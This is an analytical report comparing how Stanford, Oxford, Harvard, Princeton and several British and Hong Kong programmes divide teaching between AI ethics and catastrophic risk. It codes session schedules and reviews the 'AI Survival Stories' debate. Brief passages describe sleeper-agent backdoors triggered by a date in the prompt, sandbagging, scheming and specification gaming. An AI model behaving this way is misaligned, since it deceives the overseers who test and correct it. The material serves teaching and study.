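Only one of the three chapters in the third part is about ethics, and the other two are about cooperation and governance. The ethics chapter discusses fairness within a wider treatment of which values a machine should follow, such as obeying the law or promoting human wellbeing. The six topics that Hendrycks advertises for the accompanying course show a similar emphasis. They include malicious use, rogue AI, safety engineering and international treaties, and none mentions bias, privacy or work.

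The abridged version on Coursera, titled "Introduction to AI Safety", goes further in the same direction. Its three modules cover what AI can do and what drives its progress, the major risks, and governance.

An ethicist could object that the book treats ethics too much as a question of what to build into a machine. Much of AI ethics is about who gets to decide, who profits, and whether anyone should build the system at all. If a care company wants to replace its night staff with cameras and an AI model, residents might object that nobody asked them, and staff might object to losing their jobs, even if the company has programmed the model with excellent values.

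The book's chapters on collective action and governance do deal with power and conflicts between groups, and Hendrycks insists that safety depends on the people and institutions around an AI system as well as on the system itself. That answers part of the objection, but a chapter on why companies race each other is a poor substitute for one on surveillance at work. A teacher who wanted an equal balance would have to add readings on present harms.

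The book also differs from the Stanford course in having one main point of view. In an endorsement printed in the book, the Harvard computer scientist Boaz Barak calls it the most comprehensive exposition of the case that AI raises catastrophic risks, and recommends it even to readers who disagree with some of the arguments. Publishers choose endorsements to sell books, so this is weak evidence of quality, but it does describe the book as a case for a position. Stanford's reading list for lecture 20 includes *Superintelligence Strategy*, which Hendrycks co-wrote, alongside work by people who see the future quite differently.

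A single author helps beginners because the terms stay the same and each chapter can build on the last. Stanford students have to reconcile lawyers, philosophers and engineers who may mean different things by "safety". A teacher could keep the advantages of a single author and add some disagreement by assigning the book's first chapter with *AI as Normal Technology*. The order of topics also matters, because a class that runs out of time would miss the material on existential risk at Stanford, but governance and perhaps ethics with this book.

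The evidence of the book's use comes from outside university degrees. *AI Safety & Society Textbook* (Smith, 2025), a message to a mailing list for researchers, reports that the Center for AI Safety had used the book to teach more than 500 students in its own virtual course by June 2025. This does not show that any graduate programme has adopted the book, or how students who used it compare with those who took a mixed syllabus like Stanford's.

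## Technical safety courses that add ethics at Stanford and Oxford

Students on Stanford's "Introduction to AI Safety" (CS120) and Oxford's "AI Safety and Alignment" spend most of their time learning how developers train AI models, how researchers test them and how attackers make them fail. They spend a session or a day on ethics. They all study alignment, but they can more easily miss present harms than students on Cambridge's ethics MPhil, who all study bias and power but do not all study catastrophic risk.

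### Who can take CS120

Max Lamparth, a physicist by training, created CS120 as a postdoctoral fellow. According to Stanford's page *Max Lamparth*, he held posts at CISAC, the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative and the Stanford Center for AI Safety, which is separate from the similarly named non-profit that Hendrycks directs. Two of the three professors who advised his teaching, Steve Luby and Paul Edwards, also teach "Preventing Human Extinction". The course therefore has closer links to existential-risk research than its schedule suggests.

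Lamparth first taught the course in spring 2024, when it was also numbered STS 10. The Stanford Existential Risks Initiative still lists that version, whose description identifies alignment, ethics and governance as areas that urgently need progress. The later description focuses on technical challenges and includes fairness as one problem among several.

CS120 is formally an undergraduate course, because Stanford's beginning graduate courses in computer science are numbered from 200. But Stanford's *MS* page on additional electives says that master's students in the subject can count most computer science courses numbered 112 or above as electives if their adviser and the programme's administrator approve the overall plan. The degree requires 45 units and STS 10 was worth three, so the course would make up about 7% of it. Other graduate students can audit CS120 if there is room.

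### Coding the 2024 sessions

The Stanford (2024) schedule lists 19 class meetings for that autumn, including an optional machine learning recap. The table groups the other 18 by subject and codes them, mainly by title, under the same strict and broad rules as before.

| Subject | Sessions | Catastrophic risk | AI ethics or present harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| What "safe AI" means | 1 | Doubtful | No |
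| Reward functions, human preferences and alignment | 3 | Broad | No |
| The effect of data | 1 | None | Yes |
| Attacks on AI systems | 1 | Shared | No |
| Why AI safety matters today | 1 | None | Doubtful |
| Decisions and validation in safety-critical systems | 2 | None | No |
| Interpretability and explanation | 2 | Shared | No |
| Alignment with many values, and AI ethics | 1 | Broad | Yes |
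| The trouble with treating AI as human | 1 | None | Doubtful |
| Technical AI governance | 1 | Doubtful | No |
| What intelligence is, and whether it wants anything | 1 | Doubtful | No |
| Attributing model behaviour | 1 | None | No |
| Scalable oversight | 1 | Broad | No |
| Guest lecture with no announced subject | 1 | None | No |

No session title mentions catastrophic or existential risk, so the share is zero under the strict rule. Five sessions (28%) clearly meet the broad rule, and eight (44%) do if the doubtful ones are included. Only two sessions (11%) are clearly about AI ethics or present harms, or four (22%) with the doubtful ones.

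The lecture on data counts as ethics because the course description pairs fairness with the limits of data. A model that learns to spot skin cancer mostly from pictures of pale skin, for example, may miss it on dark skin. The lecture on whether intelligence wants anything is a doubtful example of teaching about existential risk. Many arguments for existential risk depend on the assumption that an AI system could acquire goals of its own, but a class can debate that question without mentioning extinction.

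Scalable oversight, the subject of the last class, is the problem of supervising AI when people can no longer check its work unaided. If a model writes 100,000 lines of code, a reviewer might use a second model to look for faults, but then needs a reason to trust the second model. Banks already face this problem with ordinary software, and it would be much more serious with a deceptive system.

The two sessions on safety-critical systems use "safety" in an older engineering sense. For example, software that keeps aircraft apart has to work in rare conditions that nobody has seen in flight, so engineers search for failures in simulation. Several of the courses that Stanford's Center for AI Safety recommends teach this kind of safety, through robots, control and validation, and a student could spend a whole degree on it while learning very little about bias or extinction.

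### Ethics inside a training method

The only session with "ethics" in its title was a guest lecture by Jared Moore, "Multivalue Alignment and AI Ethics". It came four weeks after two lectures on human preferences, and the connection is easy to see in the way developers commonly train chatbots:

1. People compare pairs of answers and choose the one they prefer.
2. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to give each answer a score that predicts those choices.
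3. Developers adjust the chatbot so that its answers earn higher scores.

In the usual formula, the chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^−(*r*A − *r*B)), where *r*A and *r*B are the two scores. If 70 of 100 people prefer A, the scores fit best when *r*A − *r*B = ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. A chatbot that only maximises its score will then give answer A every time, including to the 30 people who prefer B. If most of those 30 share a religion or come from one region, the method overrides a minority's preference without anyone having decided that it should.

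Collecting more comparisons would make the scores more accurate but would not settle whether the majority should win. A developer could give different answers to different groups, look for an answer that everyone can tolerate, or refuse to take sides, and each choice needs a moral argument. The main advantage of putting ethics inside a technical course is that students who have just learned the method can see exactly where the moral choice is, whereas students in a philosophy seminar might discuss "AI values" without knowing that such scores exist.

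But much of AI ethics does not come up this way. No reward function determines whether a police force should buy facial recognition, or who owns the data behind it. An engineering course can easily leave students thinking that ethics begins only after someone has decided to build the system. The same objection applies to Hendrycks's textbook.

### A statement about who writes on existential risk

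Outside its readings, CS120 refers directly to existential risk only in the diversity section of its course page. The section says that white men living in high-income countries have written much of the recent work on existential risk, especially on longtermism. It adds that the teachers deliberately chose work by a broader range of scholars, and it encourages students to consider how each author's social, economic and political position "informs their views".

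This applies a method from AI ethics to the study of catastrophe. People who have lived under a military government might worry more about a state using AI to stay in power permanently than about an AI system escaping control, and a field with few such people could neglect the first danger. But an author's background cannot show whether an argument is sound, and a student would be wrong to dismiss a paper on deceptive models because of who wrote it. The statement therefore works best as a prompt to look for missing questions.

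The web page's paragraph on existential risk also fits the course oddly, since no session has that as its stated subject. One paragraph does not amount to teaching the subject. It would suit "Preventing Human Extinction" better, and Lamparth may have adapted it from teaching material at the Existential Risks Initiative.

CS120 gives students less choice in assessment than Cambridge's MPhil or "Governing Artificial Intelligence". Students take a weekly quiz on the lectures and required readings, so they cannot answer questions only on a favourite subject. The final project counts for a third of the grade and can be an experiment, a literature review or a set of policy recommendations. Two peer reviews made up another tenth in 2024. Later quizzes covered less, to leave time for projects, so the quizzes probably tested the early lectures on alignment more thoroughly than the final week's material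 on scalable oversight. A student could skip the quiz after the ethics lecture and lose only a small part of the grade.

### The 2025 version and after

Lamparth changed the guests in 2025, and the course no longer had a session on ethics. The new schedule has 16 meetings, plus an optional recap, a recorded lecture with optional attendance and two optional project workshops (Stanford, 2025).

| Measure | Autumn 2024, 18 sessions | Autumn 2025, 16 sessions |
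|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risk, strict rule | 0 | 0 |
| Catastrophic risk, broad rule, clear cases | 5 (28%) | 3 (19%) |
| Catastrophic risk, broad rule, with doubtful cases | 8 (44%) | 6 (38%) |
| Ethics or present harms, clear cases | 2 (11%) | 2 (13%) |
| Ethics or present harms, with doubtful cases | 4 (22%) | 5 (31%) |

Two guests from OpenAI spoke on AI and mental health, clearly a present-harm topic. Another guest's lecture on social-choice theory, the study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision, partly overlapped with Moore's. For example, if a third of users rank three answers A, B, C, a third rank them B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B, then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds B to C, and two thirds C to A. No set of scores can reproduce that cycle. Deb Raji, who is known for auditing facial-recognition systems, also gave a guest lecture, but the schedule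 didn't list its subject.

The total share given to ethics hardly changed, but the topics depended heavily on which guest speakers were available. Fairness stayed in the lecture on data, which Lamparth taught himself. A department that wanted to guarantee the other ethics topics would have to assign them to the regular teacher.

Lamparth's own concerns are hard to assign to just one of the two agendas. In a 2026 interview, Obeid, a programme manager at Stanford's Hoover Institution, asked him which risks worried him most over the next two to five years. He named pressure to deploy AI too early, for example in mental health support or military decisions, and the concentration of power in a few companies. The question covered only the near future, so his answer does not show what he thinks of longer-term dangers.

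Students in autumn 2025 could study more ethics in other courses in the same department. Stanford's *Course Schedule* for that term listed "Equity and Governance for AI", "Algorithmic Fairness" and "Governing Artificial Intelligence". On the preliminary timetable, none of them clashed with CS120, although the equity course overlapped with "Governing Artificial Intelligence". A master's student could therefore have combined CS120 with two courses closer to AI ethics.

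Stanford does not appear to have scheduled CS120 for 2026–27. On 25 November 2026 the course website still showed the previous autumn's schedule, and the university's *Course Schedule* for winter 2026–27 does not include the course. Stanford could still offer it in spring, as it did in 2024.

### A governance course that ends with existential risk

Lamparth and Anka Reuel also taught "Introduction to AI Governance" in winter 2025, with Sanmi Koyejo and Paul Edwards. The course was cross-listed as STS 14 and CS 134 and was open to students from all backgrounds. Like CS120, it is numbered as an undergraduate course but could count as an elective for a master's in computer science.

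The course met once a week for ten weeks. Stanford published a summary of nearly every lecture, so the coding is more reliable than for CS120:

| Week | Subject | Catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | What AI governance is and why people need it | None |
| 2 | Data, transparency and copyright | None |
| 3 | What makes a good evaluation | Doubtful |
| 4 | The Chinese AI company DeepSeek | Doubtful |
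| 5 | Jailbreaks and other attacks | Shared |
| 6 | Open and closed models | Broad |
| 7 | American, European and Chinese rules | Broad |
| 8 | International governance | Doubtful |
| 9 | Western values in AI systems | None |
| 10 | The future of AI and its governance | Strict and broad |

One lecture in ten meets the strict rule and three in ten meet the broad rule, or six in ten if the doubtful lectures are included. The shares are the same for most students on "Governing Artificial Intelligence", which Reuel and Koyejo also teach. Week 6 counts because it covered SB 1047, a failed California bill on the most capable AI models.

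The last lecture examined arguments for and against the idea that AI threatens humanity's existence. It also covered what developers would need to reach AGI, likely progress in agents and reasoning, ways to reduce false answers, and how governance might have to change, so the discussion of extinction may have been short. But after nine weeks of preparation, students had studied why tests of AI are often unreliable and could ask what evidence would show that a system was dangerous.

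The previous week's lecture was about whose values AI follows, including how AI systems absorb Western norms and push other perspectives aside. The next was about whether AI could destroy everyone. A teacher could have connected the two topics by asking who should decide how much risk of extinction is acceptable, but neither lecture's summary includes that question.

Students could write a two-page paper on each lecture from 2 to 9, or one long paper at the end. Those who relied on the short papers had to write about the lecture on Western values but not the one on existential risk. Attendance was mandatory, so they should at least have heard the arguments in the existential risk lecture. Extending the short papers to week 10 would have required two more pages from each student.

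The course appears to have run only once. Max Lamparth's Stanford profile lists it for 2024–25 but not for the following year, and the winter 2026–27 timetable does not include it.

### Oxford's five days on alignment

Oxford's course is shorter and more advanced, and it focuses much more on alignment. Fazl Barez, who leads a research group on technical safety and governance in the engineering department, launched it in October 2025 for the Centre for Doctoral Training in Autonomous Intelligent Machines and Systems (AIMS). *AI Safety and Alignment* (2025) lists experience of training neural networks and proficiency in probability and optimisation as prerequisites.

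The course had three hours of lectures each morning and a three-hour lab each afternoon from Monday to Thursday, followed by a day of guest speakers. Any Oxford student could attend the lectures and the guest day, but the labs were for AIMS students only. Over the four days, an AIMS student therefore had 24 hours of lectures and labs, while a philosophy student could attend only the 12 hours of lectures.

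Monday's lectures on the alignment problem distinguished outer alignment (whether the stated objective matches what people want) from inner alignment (whether the trained system pursues that objective). In the lab, students studied both kinds of failure in grid worlds, which are tiny simulated environments made of squares. In specification gaming, the system does exactly what the objective rewards, but not what people want. For example, a cleaning robot that earns a point for each piece of rubbish it collects might empty the bin and collect everything again. In goal misgeneralisation, the objective is fine but the system learns a different goal. If the exit is always in the top right corner during training, an agent may learn to go to that corner and keep going there after the exit has moved.

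The day also covered models that might deceive people. Sandbagging means deliberately doing badly on a test, perhaps to hide a dangerous ability. Scheming means pursuing hidden aims while appearing to cooperate.

**Tuesday** was about training and evaluation. Students worked with human feedback, described above, and with Constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and revises its own answers according to written principles. The lectures also covered weak-to-strong generalisation. In a typical experiment, researchers train a strong model on a weaker model's imperfect answers and measure how far it outperforms the weaker one. The weak model represents people who may one day have to supervise AI more capable than themselves.

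Wednesday covered interpretability and monitoring. The lab taught activation patching, a way to find which part of a model carries a piece of information. Students might ask a model for the capital of France and then of Italy, copying some internal values from the first run into the second. If the second answer changes from Rome to Paris, those values probably carry information about the country. The case study was about sleeper agents, models that behave well until a trigger appears. In the best-known example, from 2024, researchers at Anthropic trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert weaknesses when it gave 2024. Later safety training did not reliably remove this behaviour.

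**Thursday: "sociotechnical" aspects.** The lectures covered governance, economics and security, and the lab was a policy exercise.

Friday's four guest speakers were Yoshua Bengio, Neel Nanda and Joslyn Barnhart of Google DeepMind, and Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. The syllabus did not list their topics.

All four days of lectures meet the broad rule, because even Thursday's title refers to alignment. But the syllabus never mentions catastrophic or existential risk, so the strict share is zero. This is the largest gap between the two counts of any course in these comparisons. The strict figure is clearly misleading here, because many predictions of catastrophe centre on a model that hides its abilities from its testers and waits for a trigger, and a course can teach that mechanism in detail without mentioning catastrophe.

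### Whether Thursday covers present harms

Thursday's listed topics were governance frameworks and coordination, the economic impacts of transformative AI, and security applications and dual-use risks. A dual-use technology, such as a model that helps to design either vaccines or viruses, has both peaceful and harmful uses. The list did not include bias, privacy, surveillance or accountability.

Economics is the closest topic to AI ethics, where labour is a standard subject. But "transformative AI" usually means systems that would change the economy as much as the Industrial Revolution did. A lecture on it is more likely to discuss the effects of AI that can do most jobs than how a delivery company's software sets its drivers' routes today. Going by the syllabus, the day is mainly about governance, economics and security, and "sociotechnical" does not mean AI ethics.

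The syllabus did not require discussion of present harms, but they could still have come up. Students could have chosen one for the policy exercise, and Barez's research interests include accountability and the effects of AI on human agency, according to Oxford's *Fazl Barez*.

To pass, AIMS students had to take part in all four labs and write a 1,500-word report on one way that alignment can fail. Their assessed work therefore had to cover a subject that counts under the broad rule, which was not required in the courses at Cambridge or in "Governing Artificial Intelligence" at Stanford. The report was due the following Monday, so few students could have read widely outside the course. A student interested in present harms could write about a hiring model that reproduces a company's past prejudices, as an example of a badly specified objective, but most of the failures covered in the lectures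 concerned more capable systems.

Barez could bring ethics into the course without adding a lecture. Monday's lab might include a simulated lender that learns to use postcode as a substitute for income, because this is the same kind of mistake as learning to go to the corner instead of the exit. Students would then have to consider who the error harms as well as how to detect it.

Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI has no visible part in the course, and the syllabus doesn't identify anyone as a member of the institute. Its philosophers would be obvious guests for a day on society. As of December 2026, Oxford still lists the course among Barez's teaching, along with one on interpretability, but the course website gives only the 2025 dates. It is unclear whether the content has changed since then.

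### Harvard and Princeton

Two graduate courses from ordinary computer science departments help show whether a combined centre makes a difference. Boaz Barak taught "AI Safety" at Harvard in autumn 2025. In his introduction, Windows on Theory's *AI Safety Course Intro Blog*, he lists questions that include which AI capabilities could lead to catastrophe, how to find early warning signs, and how AI will affect mass surveillance, individual freedom and war. He warned that the class would probably not reach many of the questions on the list.

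Harvard's *CS 2881R* (2025) lists 13 classes. Most cover subjects such as attacks, scheming, interpretability and self-improving AI. Three classes, on the economy, emotional reliance on AI, and military and surveillance uses, deal at least partly with present harms. The class on emotional reliance is counted because of its title, but its listed topics are regulation, standards and audits. A fourth class, on content policies, might also count. No class is specifically about bias.

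Barak also works at OpenAI and disclosed this as a potential conflict of interest. The company's chief economist gave the guest lecture on jobs and inequality, and OpenAI staff spoke on mental health at Stanford. Such speakers may know facts that outsiders don't, but their employer has an interest in how students judge these harms. A second guest from outside the industry, such as a union researcher or a psychiatrist, would have been useful.

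In spring 2025 Peter Henderson taught Princeton's seminar, *COS 598A*, which gave more attention to power and law. One of its 12 meetings covered concentrated power, liability and regulation, and its readings included a paper on using compensation law to reduce catastrophic risk and another on Amazon and competition law. A second meeting covered economic impacts. Half of a third was about the social setting in which organisations use AI, and its suggested readings included a study of software that screens reports of child abuse and one that Lamparth co-wrote on how language models might escalate a military crisis.

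Students chose which of the offered papers to debate, so none was required reading. In each debate, one student presented a paper, two defended it and two criticised it, and the audience scored it before and after. The debates were about the quality of a single paper, though the format would also be a good way to debate the AI ethics and catastrophic risk agendas against each other. Half the grade came from a group project on any of the course's themes.

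| Course | Sessions | Clearly on AI ethics or present harms | With doubtful cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford CS120, 2024 | 18 | 2 (11%) | 4 (22%) |
| Stanford CS120, 2025 | 16 | 2 (13%) | 5 (31%) |
| Stanford STS 14/CS 134 | 10 | 1 (10%) | 2 (20%) |
| Oxford, days of lectures | 4 | 0 | 1 (25%) |
| Harvard CS 2881R | 13 | 3 (23%) | 4 (31%) |
| Princeton COS 598A | 12 | 3 (25%) | 4 (33%) |

Harvard and Princeton had a higher share of clear cases than the technical courses at Stanford or Oxford. The difference is only a session or two and depends on counting Princeton's half-meeting in full, so it does not show that Harvard and Princeton integrate the subjects better. It is some evidence, though, that a safety course can include present harms without a combined centre. Oxford has an institute for AI ethics, but its safety course listed no clear session on the subject, while Henderson included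 three in an ordinary seminar. The teacher's interests and choice of guests probably matter more than a centre does.

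## Ethics courses that add existential risk at Oxford and elsewhere

Philosophy courses on AI ethics usually treat existential risk as one topic among several, if they cover it at all. A student might spend one class on whether AI could destroy humanity and the rest of the term on subjects such as robot rights, biased algorithms and weapons. The technical safety courses have the opposite balance. Oxford offers master's students a week on existential risk, but its Institute for Ethics in AI does not appear to run it.

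### What Oxford's institute teaches

The Institute for Ethics in AI does not appear to award a degree. Its entry in Mapping the Arts and Humanities, updated in September 2026, lists fellowships, doctoral scholarships, an essay prize and an executive course, but no master's or doctoral programme. The executive course lasts three days and is for senior leaders, according to the institute's *Institute launches new Oxford Executive Programme in Ethical AI Leadership*.

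The Institute for Ethics in AI supports doctoral students in other departments through its *DPhil Scholarships*, which offer up to two fully funded places for 2026–27. Candidates may come from any discipline if they take a humanities-based approach, but their own department must nominate them. One current scholar, Desiree Cho, is studying for a DPhil in computer science.

Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, which houses the institute, offers graduate students few classes on AI. The University of Oxford's *Philosophy Lecture Year Plan for 2025-26* (2025) lists 39 graduate classes, and none has AI in its title. Philosophy of Intelligence and Practical Ethics, at 16 hours each, are the most likely to cover it. The faculty's eight hours of lectures called "The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Digital Technology" are for undergraduates. Emma Curran, the institute's lecturer who writes about risk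 and the far future, helps teach the political philosophy part of a seminar for the BPhil, Oxford's main graduate degree in philosophy. The plan does not give that seminar's topics.

The institute's role in computer science degrees is less clear. A speaker at *Ethics in AI Education*, a University of Oxford seminar from the institute's early days, announced a new philosophy post that was created because of the institute and included teaching ethics to computer scientists. Such teaching does not appear in the current list of programmes, though it may continue within the department.

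### A week on the MSt in Practical Ethics

The week-long module in the University of Oxford's *Artificial Intelligence Ethics* next runs from 14 to 18 June 2027. Students on the MSt in Practical Ethics can take it towards their degree, and other people can take it as a short course for £2,865. It has five parts:

| Part | Subject | Catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | What AI is, and whether developing it is a pressing ethical matter | None |
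| 2 | Whether people may create or destroy an AI, and when it would have moral status | None |
| 3 | How to design an ethical AI, for example with fixed rules like Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics | Doubtful |
| 4 | Whether AI inherently threatens humans, and whether alignment is possible | Strict and broad |
| 5 | War drones, autonomous vehicles, sex robots and medical diagnosis | None |

The strict share is one part in five, or 20%, twice the share in Stanford's "Governing Artificial Intelligence". If the teachers divide the week equally, the fourth part gets about a day. By a "threat to humans", the teachers probably mean something larger than a factory robot that injures workers, because this part also covers humanity's "existential aims".

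The outline gives more space to AI as a threat to humanity than to any standard subject of AI ethics. It does not mention bias, privacy, surveillance or jobs, though these could easily come up in the fifth part, for example in a discussion of biased diagnostic systems. An ethics course can therefore neglect present harms much as a technical one can.

Students who want credit write one essay of up to 3,500 words. The description lists no essay questions, so a student may be able to pass without writing about the threat from AI. The module appears to be optional within the MSt. The outline for 2025–26 was the same, although AI changed a great deal between the two years.

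### Seminars on autonomy and the far future

The institute itself contributes to graduate teaching mainly through a seminar from its Laboratory for Human-Centered AI (HAI Lab). Philipp Koralus, a philosopher who directs the lab, teaches the seminar with the entrepreneur Brendan McCord. It is mainly for graduate students in philosophy and computer science, who have to apply for a place. Neither year's description mentions credit or a mark, so the seminar probably doesn't count towards a degree.

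Cosmos Institute's *2025 Oxford Seminar* (2025) lists weeks on truth-seeking AI, inquiry, privacy, decentralised AI, collective intelligence, democratic deliberation and human autonomy, followed by a clinic for student projects. None of the eight weeks was about catastrophe, though the week on collective intelligence included a reading on aligning recommender systems with human values.

The 2026 seminar was about human autonomy in an age of AI agents (Koralus and McCord, 2026, *Philosophy, AI, and Innovation Grad Seminar*). Students learned to use an AI coding agent, and visitors included a co-founder of Anthropic and a co-founder of Hugging Face. The strict share was again zero, although the syllabus left some readings to be announced.

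Both seminars still came close to what some philosophers count as an existential catastrophe, in which people survive but can no longer make meaningful choices. In 2025 students read Tocqueville's chapter on the despotism that democracies have to fear, in which a mild and helpful government gradually takes over its citizens' decisions. A teacher could ask what would happen if AI systems did the same. But the seminars focused mainly on how to build AI that supports people's autonomy. Students also read Hayek and Polanyi on the benefits of leaving inquiry to many independent people, which could make them wary of safety plans that put all powerful AI under one authority.

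An older Oxford class, led by William MacAskill and Christian Tarsney over eight weeks in 2019, dealt with the moral case for worrying about extinction. The Global Priorities Institute's *Global Priorities Research* (2022) presents a 12-week graduate syllabus that grew out of that class. Its subject is longtermism, and its overview does not mention AI, so none of its advertised themes concern AI catastrophe.

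One week of the syllabus covers "fanaticism", philosophers' term for the willingness to stake everything on tiny probabilities. This problem affects many arguments about extinction. Suppose one project will certainly save a million lives, while another has a one-in-a-billion chance of saving 10^16 future lives. On average the second saves 10^16 × 10^−9 = 10 million lives, so anyone who simply maximises the expected number of lives saved must choose it, even though it will almost certainly achieve nothing. The problem is much less serious for AI if the chance of catastrophe is several per cent.

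### The argument of "AI Survival Stories"

In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026) argue that the chance is at least that high on fairly cautious assumptions. Their paper is the required reading for the last of 12 lectures in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, a summer course at Exeter College, Oxford. Simon Goldstein also assigns it in *Artificial Intelligence*, a course on catastrophic risk at the University of Hong Kong. Both courses are for undergraduates, but the paper is a good example of what philosophers can teach about the subject.

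It starts from an argument with two premises. The first is that AI systems will become extremely powerful, and the second is that if they do, they will destroy humanity. People survive if either premise is false. Cappelen and colleagues identify four main ways this could happen, which they call survival stories:

| Survival story | Why humanity survives | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | Scientific barriers keep AI from becoming powerful enough | Money and talent keep improving AI, and millions of systems at human level could be dangerous without being superintelligent |
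| Cultural plateau | Humanity bans the research | Each company or country gains by continuing while the others stop |
| Alignment | Powerful AI has goals that give it no reason to destroy people | AI and people may compete for resources and control |
| Oversight | People reliably detect and disable dangerous systems | Small risks accumulate |

The first two stories make the first premise false, and the other two make the second false. "Destroy" here covers extinction, a drastic fall in population that lasts thousands of years, and the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices. It does not cover a future in which AI governs the world but leaves people largely free in their personal lives.

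Oversight is especially hard because the period in question is a few thousand years. Even if oversight kept the chance of destruction to one in a thousand each year, the chance of surviving 3,000 years would be only about 5% (0.999^3000). A critic could reply that few dangers look manageable over such a long period, and that governments need to know about the next 20 years. Over 20 years, the same annual risk gives a 98% chance of survival.

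To estimate the overall risk, Cappelen and colleagues treat the stories as layers of protection. Let *t*, *c*, *a* and *o* be the chances that technical plateau, cultural plateau, alignment and oversight succeed, each on the assumption that the earlier layers have failed. Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail, so the probability is

(1 − *t*)(1 − *c*)(1 − *a*)(1 − *o*).

| Chance of success for each layer | Probability of destruction |
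|---|---|
| 90% for each | 0.01% |
| 50% for each | 6.25% |
| 10% for each | 65.6% |
| Technical 10%, cultural 20%, alignment 50%, oversight 40% | 21.6% |

A person who gives all four layers the same chance of success must put that chance above about 68% to get a risk below 1%. Cappelen and colleagues conclude that anyone who dismisses the risk must be unreasonably confident in the survival stories. But the four estimates have to come from outside the formula, and small changes to them change the result a lot. The paper also contains an arithmetic error that students could find themselves. For someone who gives each layer between a 5% and 25% chance, it puts the risk between roughly 24% and 81%, but the lower figure should be 32%, because 0.75^4 is about 0.32.

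Different stories also support different policies. Someone who relies on oversight should try to prevent every accident. Someone who relies on a ban has a more awkward choice, because governments may not agree to one until something terrible happens. Cappelen and colleagues imagine that in 2030 a safety device stops an AI system from destroying a small city. Nobody bans further research, and in 2040 a stronger system gets past the device and destroys humanity. They propose "accident leveraging", which means preparing to turn any accident that happens into support for a ban.

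### Replies from other philosophers

The journal that published the paper also printed several replies. Rory Svarc objected that conflict need not lead to destruction, since rival states often have conflicting goals without wiping each other out. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne answered that states deter each other because they have roughly comparable power, whereas people may be unable to deter a much more powerful AI.

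Leonard Dung pointed out that the four survival stories may not be the only ones. In a world with many powerful AI systems, for instance, the aligned ones might restrain the others. Leaving out a story makes the calculated risk too high, so Dung treats the result as an upper bound. Cappelen and colleagues accept this in principle but doubt the overestimate is large, and are willing to add Dung's example as a fifth story.

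The reply by Kate Vredenburgh, a philosopher at the London School of Economics (LSE), is the most useful for a course that covers both agendas. It relies on Atoosa Kasirzadeh's distinction between decisive risks, such as nuclear war, which strike suddenly, and accumulative risks, such as financial crises, which build up as connected systems become fragile. Banks can run down their reserves for years without visible disaster before one shock brings many of them down together.

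If AI risk accumulates in this way, a technical plateau might not protect anyone. Hospitals, armies and power companies could become dependent on fairly ordinary AI that nobody monitors properly. There might be no early accident to provoke a ban, because the system would seem robust until it reached a tipping point. Poor accountability, which AI ethicists already study as a present harm, could then help cause a catastrophe. Cappelen and colleagues reply that their long period already allows for slow disasters. On their definition, AI that gradually causes extinction counts as extremely powerful, even if no single system seems impressive. This saves the taxonomy, but "technical plateau" then means something much less familiar than an end to progress in AI.

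Vredenburgh also explains why precaution may fail. Suppose each of 1,000 uses of AI adds an independent 0.01% chance of catastrophe. A regulator who considers each use separately may reasonably approve them all, yet together they create a risk of nearly 10%. Privacy could erode in the same way as a city adds cameras that each seem harmless.

Her last objection, a moral one, is that a regulator who deliberately kept safety rules weak, hoping an accident would lead to a ban, would be using the victims merely as a means. Cappelen and colleagues reply that they support using accidents that happen, not causing or allowing them. That is a fair reply to the charge of intending harm. But they also say that supporters of accident leveraging may have reason to prefer liability, which makes companies pay after an accident, to requiring a licence beforehand, partly because liability is less likely to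 prevent accidents. A class could discuss whether that preference is compatible with their reply.

### Three British modules

Graduate modules with similar names differ greatly in how much of this debate they cover. The University of Edinburgh's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, LSE's *The Ethics of Data and AI* and Durham University's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Data Science* published topic lists for 2025–26. The present-harms column includes only clear cases of bias, privacy, accountability, power, labour or misinformation.

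| Module | Taught hours | Listed topics | Catastrophic risk, strict rule | Catastrophic risk, broad rule | Present harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edinburgh | 22 | 8 | 1 (13%) | 1 (13%) | 2 (25%) |
| LSE | 25 | 5 | 0 | 0, or 1 (20%) with a doubtful case | 2 (40%) |
| Durham | 14 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 8 (80%) |

Edinburgh is the only one of the three that clearly adds existential risk to an ethics course. The course also covers topics such as biased algorithms, the future of jobs, warfare, self-driving cars and falling in love with an AI. Existential threats would get nearly three hours if the teachers divided the time equally among the topics. Two of the nine questions on a separate list are about alignment and the threat to humanity, which raises the broad share to 22% on that list. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* is on the representative reading list, although the readings change each year.

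Edinburgh's teaching method could suit the subject well. Students work in small teams, and the teacher may tell a team to argue for or against a view or to look for fallacies in an argument. This makes students find reasons for a position they might otherwise dismiss. But most of the mark comes from two essays, worth 40% and 55%, and the course description doesn't require either to be about existential risk. A student could therefore study existential risk only as one topic in class, where participation counts for just 5% of the mark.

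The listed topics for the LSE module are intelligence, the governance of data, racism in technology, explanation, and how to embed human values in AI systems. None of these topics or the listed readings is explicitly about extinction, though the question about values could lead either to alignment or to the design of a fairer benefits system. Vredenburgh is one of the two convenors, so the module's narrower scope is not due to a lack of expertise. Students might still hear about extinction, since the list gives only some of the questions the course might consider.

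Durham's list is almost entirely about present harms, including gender bias in language models, racial bias in facial recognition, the use of private medical data, and algorithms in policing and sentencing. The module is for students who will apply ethics to data science, and its only summative assessment is a 3,000-word policy brief. The focus on bias suits these students because they may have to find and correct it in their first job, and few of them will have to decide whether to ban superintelligence. However, they may work on systems powerful enough to be misused, which the list does not mention.

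### A full degree in Hong Kong

HKU's MA in AI, Ethics and Society, taught by the Department of Philosophy, extends this arrangement to a whole degree. HKU's *Regulations for the Degree of Master of Arts* require 60 credits: three core courses (27 credits), three electives (18) and a portfolio of written work (15).

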